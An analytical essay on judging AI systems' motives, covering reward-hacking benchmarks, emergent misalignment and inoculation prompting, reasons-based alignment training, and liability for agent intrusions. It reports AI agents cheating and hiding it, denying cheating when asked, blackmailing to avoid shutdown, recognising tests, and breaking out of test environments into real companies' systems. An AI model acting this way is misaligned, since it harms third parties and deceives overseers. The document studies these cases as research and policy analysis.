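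These results are convincing evidence that models can identify most of the considerations philosophers would raise, but weaker evidence that they have good judgment. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers were much worse. A long checklist can cover most of what matters without showing which points matter most, and Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible. The results also don't refute Kilov and colleagues' finding, since models can identify many ethical considerations while irrelevant details still affect their answers.

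Neither study is about motives. Ben could write an excellent list of reasons for delivering the medicine, with the patient's health first, and still deliver it only for the fee.

### Leaving a shortcut open

We would learn more about Ben by giving him a way to collect his fee without making the delivery. AI developers have a practical reason to run this kind of test. Many models learn from automatic checks of their work, and a model may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

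In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

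Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports the highest rate, 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large should matter to anyone choosing an agent. But even at the lowest rate, an agent given 100 such tasks has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once, if the chances are independent.

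We learn less from the rates about what the agents were trying to do. An agent that deletes another team's file may be trying to make the task look finished, or may not have checked who was using the file. Ward's test could help. If the agent would have left the file alone had the storage check been certain to pass anyway, it deleted the file in order to pass the check. Even then, it might not have known that anyone needed the file.

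A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous. The agent may care about doing the task properly, may have learned that cheating tends to get caught, or may have cheated in ways nobody noticed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or other models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them. This reliably catches use of the planted shortcuts, but an agent could still find others.

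Whether an AI agent cheats also depends on what it sees its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't seen one.

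A hospital that runs a team of agents therefore can't rely on a rate measured by testing each agent alone. The experiments also make it harder to attribute the low rates among agents working alone to a firm commitment to honest work. Similarly, Emil's motive for giving to charity depends on his surroundings, since he gives only when people are watching.

### Asking for an explanation

Asking the agent why it did something would be simpler, but the results so far are discouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

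Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model chose the suggested answer only when the hint was included, the hint had probably made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

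A dispatcher's written reasoning might likewise be only about the patient's condition when something else decided the order. Such reasoning can still be useful evidence. If a model writes that it will fake the result of a check and then does, we have good reason to think it did so on purpose. The model not mentioning a shortcut is much weaker evidence that the shortcut played no part.

A false explanation needn't be a lie. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately. People may sometimes do something similar when they explain their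 own motives.

### Looking inside

Lindsey and colleagues used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it produces an answer. Its advantage is that researchers can change part of the process and see what follows. When the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that represented Texas. Replacing it with activity that represented California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which showed that the representation of Texas had helped produce the original answer.

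Researchers could try a similar experiment on a dispatcher. They might find activity that represents how ill a patient is, and other activity that represents whether a supervisor will check the decision. If weakening the first changed the order of the list and weakening the second didn't, that would be evidence that the dispatcher was responding to need and not to supervision. But the researchers would have to identify both kinds of activity correctly, and a large model may reach the same decision in many ways.

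In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a model's aim without being told what it was. The researchers trained the model to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They gave it documents about supposed flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It went on to exploit others it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

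Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim using interpretability, searches through the training data, and conversations designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

The model was a little like Ben. It often gave users good answers, but it was aiming for a high score, and it put chocolate in its recipes to raise that score. The exercise shows that investigators with enough access can sometimes discover such an aim. It is less reassuring about aims that nobody planted, because Marks and colleagues created theirs partly through documents that described the flaws, which left unusually clear clues in the training data. If a team finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may have no hidden aim, or it may have one that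 left no such clues.

All these methods can also mislead if a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

### What a purpose predicts

A motive-based judge wants to know why the dispatcher put a patient first, so a cheating rate or a checklist is of little direct use to her. She can learn more from tests that separate possible reasons, such as making the system's reward certain, making both helping and something neutral more burdensome, or changing the patient's need alone. Interpretability could help confirm the answer. Even then, she might learn only that the patient's need guided the decision, and whether that amounts to caring about the patient depends on whether a machine can care.

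A consequentialist can use the same evidence, but only to predict what the system will do. A measured error rate may be all she needs for work that closely resembles the tests, but purposes matter more for other work. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports a similar argument, that a model that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when more is. This is plausible if the model has the same aim in both settings, but much less so if it cheated because it misunderstood one kind of task.

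Suppose the hospital is choosing between two dispatchers. The first is trying to satisfy an automatic check. It makes bad decisions in 1 per cent of ordinary cases, but in half of unfamiliar cases, where the check is a poor guide. The second responds to patients' needs and makes bad decisions in 3 per cent of ordinary cases and 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 20 of every 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, the first makes about 20 bad decisions and the second about 30. If 100 are unfamiliar, the first makes 59 and the second 32.

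The second dispatcher is the better choice if more than about 4 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, but a hospital that tested both only on ordinary cases would choose the first.

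## 2025 and 2026: training AI on reasons compared with training on behaviour

A hospital that prefers a dispatcher responsive to patients' needs still has to find a developer who can train one. Thousands of examples of good decisions may not be enough, because the same decisions can fit more than one purpose. Suppose two apprentices watch Kant's shopkeeper charge everyone a fair price. He tells one that customers are entitled to honesty, and the other that honest shops keep their customers. If a traveller who will never return comes in, the apprentices will probably treat him quite differently.

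In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments a little like this on language models. They kept the behaviour in the training examples the same, or nearly the same, and changed the reasons given for it.

### Insecure code with and without an excuse

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, meaning that they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The set consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

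Betley's team also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models misbehave widely. Betley's team suggested that this was because nobody in these sets seemed to mean harm, as someone would who slipped flaws into a customer's program.

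Both sets contained the same code, but supplying it was arguably a different act in each. A teacher who asks for a flawed program isn't deceived when she gets one, and her students may benefit from it. Mill would probably draw the same distinction, as he did between the tyrant's rescue and the kind rescuer's. So the comparison shows that the context of an answer affects what a model learns from it, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reason for the answer from the effects of its likely results or the user's consent.

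Other researchers have also found the main effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar results from training on bad advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice did more damage than obviously wrong advice, though the difference was small. This fits the apparent-malice explanation, since a subtle error looks more like an attempt to deceive.

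### Asking for the bad behaviour

If bad code is excusable when someone requests it, developers could add such requests on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction calling for the unwanted trait before each training example, and left it out when they tested the model. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English during testing but still often used capitals.

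For the insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the wider misbehaviour, although the models still wrote insecure code. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws didn't help. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, report that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it tends to remain afterwards.

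Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. Training adjusts a model to make the examples more probable, so if the instruction already makes them probable, the model doesn't have to change much. This explanation doesn't require the model to have motives or to represent anyone else's.

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmless but peculiar tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model still detects ill will in such answers, and the instruction about being evil did reduce the effect. But liking bad music involves no intent to harm, which complicates the explanation based on malice. Perhaps odd answers of any kind can move a model away from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

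Inoculation also protects less than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the code with a teaching purpose, and the resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the same questions were placed inside a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

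In a stranger case, the assistant in the training data gives answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question came in a certain format. The researchers then trained other models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these almost never called themselves Hitler when tested without the instruction, but the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers restored it. Even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the models called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

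These models are a little like Emil, who gives to charity only when people are watching. Excusing bad behaviour during training may only restrict it to certain settings, and a developer who doesn't test those settings won't find it.

### Two models that preferred cream cheese

Developers often write a specification of how a model should behave, then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step before fine-tuning in which they trained the model on a large collection of machine-written documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it.

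To see what this step does, the researchers took two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and wrote a description for each. Both descriptions gave the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by the value of affordable things and the other by the value of American culture. Each copy trained on documents about its own description, and then both trained on identical conversations about cheese.

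Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect without the conversations, so their praise for low prices or for America doesn't fully explain the result.

This experiment is cleaner than the one with insecure code because the behaviour in the examples was identical. The two copies were like the shopkeeper's apprentices, who saw the same conduct but treated new cases differently because of what he had told them.

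### An email agent about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious case, in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The researchers wrote a description that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why it is risky to assume that a good end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

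The example conversations were short, simple, and nothing like the test. The table shows how often two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the training below | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The models in the middle row hadn't trained on the documents, but their conversations also gave reasons for the good behaviour. For Qwen3-32B, this was enough to remove most of the harmful acts. When the researchers raised the number of conversations towards 80,000, it did about as well as the version with the documents. The main advantage of the documents may therefore be that the model needs far fewer conversations to reach the same result, about a tenth as many in one comparison.

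### Explanations or more rules

Developers disagree about how much of a model's description should consist of rules. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. For example, Anthropic tells Claude that, for now, not undermining human oversight takes priority over its other aims, and explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Li and colleagues contrast this approach with teaching a model clear rules, and think this difference explains some of the differences between Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

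Each approach has an argument for it. A courier told only to keep medicine out of the sun may leave it in a hot van, but he won't if he knows that heat spoils it. However, a courier who relies on his own understanding might misjudge how much heat the medicine can take, which a rule giving an exact temperature limit would prevent.

Li and colleagues compared three descriptions built on the same five rules. One gave just the rules, one added explanations, and one added enough subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful acts in the tests. Since adding subrules also helped, the improvement from adding explanations doesn't show that reasons are necessary.

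Explanations did have a clear advantage in stopping models from reinterpreting a safety rule so that it seemed to justify a harmful act, much as Holton's officials persuaded themselves that their methods weren't torture. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3-32B the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. This makes sense, because someone who knows what a rule is for can reject a reading that fits its wording but not its purpose. A subrule can rule out such a reading only if its author anticipated it.

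These tests covered only models protecting themselves or their goals, so they can't show which approach is better in general. Developers can also combine the two, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution.

### Refusing, and explaining the refusal

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had the same fault as the email agent. In a fictional scenario, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. In the tests, a model had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

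The researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. In one, an AI that inspects fishing boats could sabotage a rival system whose hurried inspections have led to accidents. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down such opportunities reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then produced new answers to such scenarios while instructing the model to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. As before, the model did the right thing, but it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations, whereas earlier it had often ignored the opportunity to misbehave. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

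In the most surprising set, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks the AI for advice. The AI faces no temptation itself. This set worked better for its size than any other, even though people who give good advice don't always follow it themselves. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
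| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on scenarios like the tests may improve the test results without making the model much better elsewhere.

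### Better data, a changed character or a recognised test

Other things changed besides the reasons, so the reasons may not have made the difference. The examples with reasoning may have been better examples. An apprentice learns little about bribes from watching a courier walk past one in silence. If the courier explains why she is refusing it, he at least learns that there was a bribe and that he should watch for others, whether or not he comes to care about her reason.

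The advice set is evidence for this explanation. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with the constitution. Without that step, training on the advice left misbehaviour at 19 per cent, hardly better than no training. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could also have improved the recommendations or made the answers more consistent. Kutasov and colleagues also got better results by adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises. The tools were of no use in the exercises, so the descriptions added variety but no reasons.

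Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of very good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to "stop at nothing" came before the examples. The instruction makes good behaviour more surprising, much as an instruction to be evil makes bad behaviour less surprising in inoculation. In both cases, the model seems to learn more from behaviour that its instructions didn't lead it to expect.

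The training may also have changed the model's character. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on a large set of such stories and documents about the constitution.

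This also explains emergent misalignment well, since hidden flaws in code suggest an author who is malicious in other ways. It is more compatible with the explanation in terms of reasons than it may seem, because giving someone's reasons is one of the best ways to convey a character. But a model may not fully adopt the new character. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and a gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

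The model may instead have learned to recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had become much better at noticing when someone was evaluating it. When Anthropic researchers weakened the internal activity linked to noticing evaluation, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests.

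Recognition could explain some of the improvement from the scenarios, but it doesn't explain the improvement from the advice well, because the advice looked nothing like the tests. The older models in these experiments also couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario, because their main training ended before Anthropic published it, though they might still have noticed that a story was contrived. The results seem to come from some mixture of better examples and a changed character, with recognition playing a smaller part.

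### How far the lessons carry

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to scenarios very unlike the examples, and that training on reasons carries over better than training on refusals alone. Most training could still carry over badly. They also acknowledged that their tests covered only a few kinds of misconduct, and that they couldn't rule out harmful acts in other situations.

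Events in the summer of 2026 support Lindsey's caution. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models for months. Motivated reasoning resembles a fault in Li's experiments, where models twisted a rule to permit what it forbade. Explanations nearly eliminated that fault in Li's test, which used five rules, but they evidently don't prevent it everywhere.

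It may also become harder to tell when training has failed to carry over. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers who rely on written reasoning could miss more.

### Learning from a reason and acting on it

Even where the training works, the reasons a model learned from may not become its motives. A girl who grows up hearing fables about honesty may later return lost wallets without a second thought. The fables help explain her honesty, but her reason for returning a wallet is that it belongs to somebody else. If she returned it only out of habit, the fables would still explain her conduct, although she would have no such reason in mind.

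Li and colleagues hope that a model will learn to do "the right thing for the right reasons", and their results show that the reasons in its training affect what it does later. But this doesn't show that the model acts for those reasons. Including them could work by strengthening certain associations, or by making the examples easier to learn from. In Kutasov's experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation a model gives to the user. A model could learn to give better explanations and make better decisions without the explanations producing the decisions, as it can learn to add and to explain addition separately. And if a model is only playing a character, training may change which character it plays without giving the model itself any motive.

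Researchers could get better evidence of whether a model acts on its reasons by changing the facts of a case, as they do in tests of moral competence. For example, they could tell the model that had learned to value affordability that Brie was now much cheaper than cream cheese. If it switched to Brie, the price would be guiding its choice, and affordability would be its reason, at least in a thin sense. If it still recommended cream cheese and cited affordability, that reason would have shaped its preference during training but would no longer control it.

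## 2026: blame and liability when a machine does harm without meaning to

Researchers can't yet say with confidence whether an AI system acts for the reasons it gives, but courts and regulators have to decide cases anyway. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, which nobody at either company had intended.

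### What the agents were after

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained credentials and some private data there, and also took control of some of OpenAI's own research systems. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

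Many agents kept working for days after they had found the right answer. They had concluded that the test would also check how they found it, though OpenAI's version didn't. Under the formal definitions of intention, this suggests they were trying to pass the test, not just find the answer.

Hugging Face's chief executive said he "strongly believed there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. He was probably right, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems as a means of passing the test, so only the harm to the company could be a side effect. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was "arguably unauthorized".

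After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left them connected. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 real systems.

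The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What its written reasoning showed | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the company was real, and in two of four runs decided that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It noted that the act would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
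| Internal research model | It concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 is the reverse of Cara, who cured a patient she thought she was poisoning. It apparently thought it was attacking a simulation, but it harmed a real company. A sincere mistake often excuses a person, but even Abelard excused the persecutors only if they hadn't been negligent in forming their belief. Mythos 5 first suspected that the company was real, then dismissed the suspicion on weak grounds, such as that a date in 2026 showed the environment was staged. Opus 4.7 has less of an excuse, since it knew the company was real.

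These comparisons assume that the models' written reasoning shows what guided them. The Record points out that Anthropic's own research gives grounds for doubt.

### Good ends and forbidden means

In *An ethicist's take*, Trumbull (2026) argues that people who debate AI risk worry too much about whether AI systems share human goals and too little about which methods the systems should be allowed to use. He cites the Hugging Face intrusion and wants companies and policymakers to decide in advance what AI agents must not treat as a tool.

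The intrusions support him, because passing a test is a harmless goal, and people had assigned it. Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a patient his medicine by nightfall and finds the pharmacy closed. If it breaks in, its goal is as good as Ana's, but it chose the wrong means. Anscombe made a similar point about people when she denied that ending a war sooner could justify killing the innocent.

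But people use agents partly to avoid choosing the means themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains that a user can set a goal and some constraints and leave the agent to work out the steps, which may be impossible to specify in advance. Any list of forbidden tools will therefore have gaps. The agent's goals still matter, because an agent with a strong enough goal of passing a test may find those gaps.

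*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. This would fill many of the gaps, since the law already forbids breaking into pharmacies and other people's computers. However, many laws forbid an act only if someone does it with a certain intention or knowledge. To avoid committing fraud, for example, an agent would need to know when it counts as trying to deceive someone.

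### When an offence requires knowledge

The same requirement makes it hard to hold anyone liable for what an AI agent does. In September 2026 a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on a California computer crime law and alleges that OpenAI gained access "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

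At least one agent had written that the access might be unauthorised, but the agents aren't defendants. OpenAI says it linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand how the agents were communicating. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. If OpenAI's account is right, the act and the knowledge that would make it an offence were spread across several people and machines, and perhaps none of them had every element of the offence.

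Since January 2026, another California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", but this doesn't show that the company knew what was happening. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ayres and Balkin had anticipated the problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They point out that AI programs, at least current ones, don't have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by using a program for work that an employee used to do. They would instead hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, which depend on how a reasonable person would have behaved and not on what anyone intended.

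American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. If a precaution would cost *B*, and without it there is a probability *P* of a loss *L*, leaving it out is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot hands over the wrong bottle once in 10,000 trips, and each mistake does £200,000 of harm. The expected harm is £20 a trip. If scanning the label would prevent these mistakes for £2 a trip, the hospital is negligent not to scan, and that judgment doesn't depend on what the robot was trying to do.

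The formula uses expected outcomes to assess the hospital's conduct, but the hospital has to pay only if a patient is actually hurt. A hospital that skipped the scan and was lucky would owe nothing, like Nagel's driver who got home safely. That is reasonable if the purpose is to compensate patients for harm, but it doesn't show that the lucky hospital is less to blame.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a similar approach when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The state calls the attack foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.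 Even if that is true, the other labs may simply have been careless too.

### Treating a machine's conduct as intentional

Objective standards fit some wrongs badly. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to sell insurance, and the agent finds that it sells more by lying about what the policies cover. If nobody told it to lie and the company took reasonable care, a customer might have no claim for negligence. But the agent made false statements because customers would believe them, which is very close to what we mean by fraud.

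In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) set out factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies. As the law firm Jones Walker explains in its summary, they separate legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns intention and responsibility. They don't want to make the system a legal person, but a court could still decide that the sales agent lied on purpose and hold the company responsible.

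This seems fair to the customer, who dealt with something that behaved like a dishonest salesman, but it could be harsh on the company if the company had no way to detect the false statements. Making the company repay the customer is easier to justify than convicting it of a crime.

Courts already treat companies as having intentions, but companies have directors whom courts can question. Shruti Rajagopalan stresses this difference between companies and AI agents in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder. She concludes that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that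 the real problem is enforcement.

### Whether being designed is an excuse

Even if a machine can act intentionally in some sense, one might excuse it because somebody else made it what it is. In 2006 the philosopher Alfred Mele described a human case in which a goddess, Diana, creates an embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up able to deliberate as well as anyone, decides that the act is best, and does it.

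Being designed doesn't by itself excuse an agent, though some people think Diana's plan excuses Ernie. Suppose Ernie's neighbour has the same abilities, came into the world in the usual way, and does the same thing for the same reasons. Neither man chose the causes that shaped him, and it is hard to see why it should matter that Ernie's included a plan. If we excuse Ernie because he didn't make himself, we also have to excuse the neighbour and everyone else.

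An agent can have a better excuse if it lacks an ability that responsibility requires, such as understanding why an act is wrong. Current AI systems may well have this excuse. Medsker and Virmani say in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that no existing system is autonomous in Kant's sense of acting on principles it has reflectively endorsed. They warn that calling a system "autonomous" after a failure distracts from the people who trained it, gave it permissions and deployed it.

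When a machine does harm, we can also blame the people who designed it. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, which may have contributed to the intrusion. A father who raises his son to steal is to blame for the thefts, but so is the son once he is old enough to know better, and blaming one doesn't excuse the other. In the Wall Street Journal report *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Bonta as rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". He would be right to reject it even if machines could be blameworthy, because their makers would still have to answer for their own choices.

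### The law in December 2026

In the United States, three members of Congress have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

A legislature that wanted to make developers liable for their models' unintended actions would have to say whose intention counts. It would make much more sense to apply the rule whenever the developer didn't intend the action. The rule would then cover the Hugging Face intrusion, even though the agents broke in deliberately. If the rule applied only when the model didn't intend the action, a victim would have to investigate the model's purposes before claiming, and might lose because the harm was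 deliberate.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that they could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. The Commission could base its case on poor risk assessment, a fault of the companies that doesn't depend on what the agents intended.

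A fine wouldn't compensate the organisations the agents entered. The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability, but Medsker and Virmani note that it has withdrawn the proposal.

### Compensating, blaming and correcting

How much a machine's purpose matters depends on why we are judging it. To compensate a victim, we usually need to know what caused the loss and who should bear the cost. Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agents wanted test answers or thought they were in a simulation. Hidalgo found that people judge machines largely by outcomes, which suits this task well. The exceptions are wrongs such as fraud, which the law defines partly by intention.

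Assigning blame requires knowing about purposes, for now mainly people's. It matters whether OpenAI's managers knew that their agents might escape, and whether they accepted the risk to move faster, as Bonta alleges. To blame the agents as well, someone would have to show what they were trying to do and that they could understand why it was wrong. The agents' written reasoning is some evidence of what they were trying to do, but much weaker evidence that they could understand why it was wrong.

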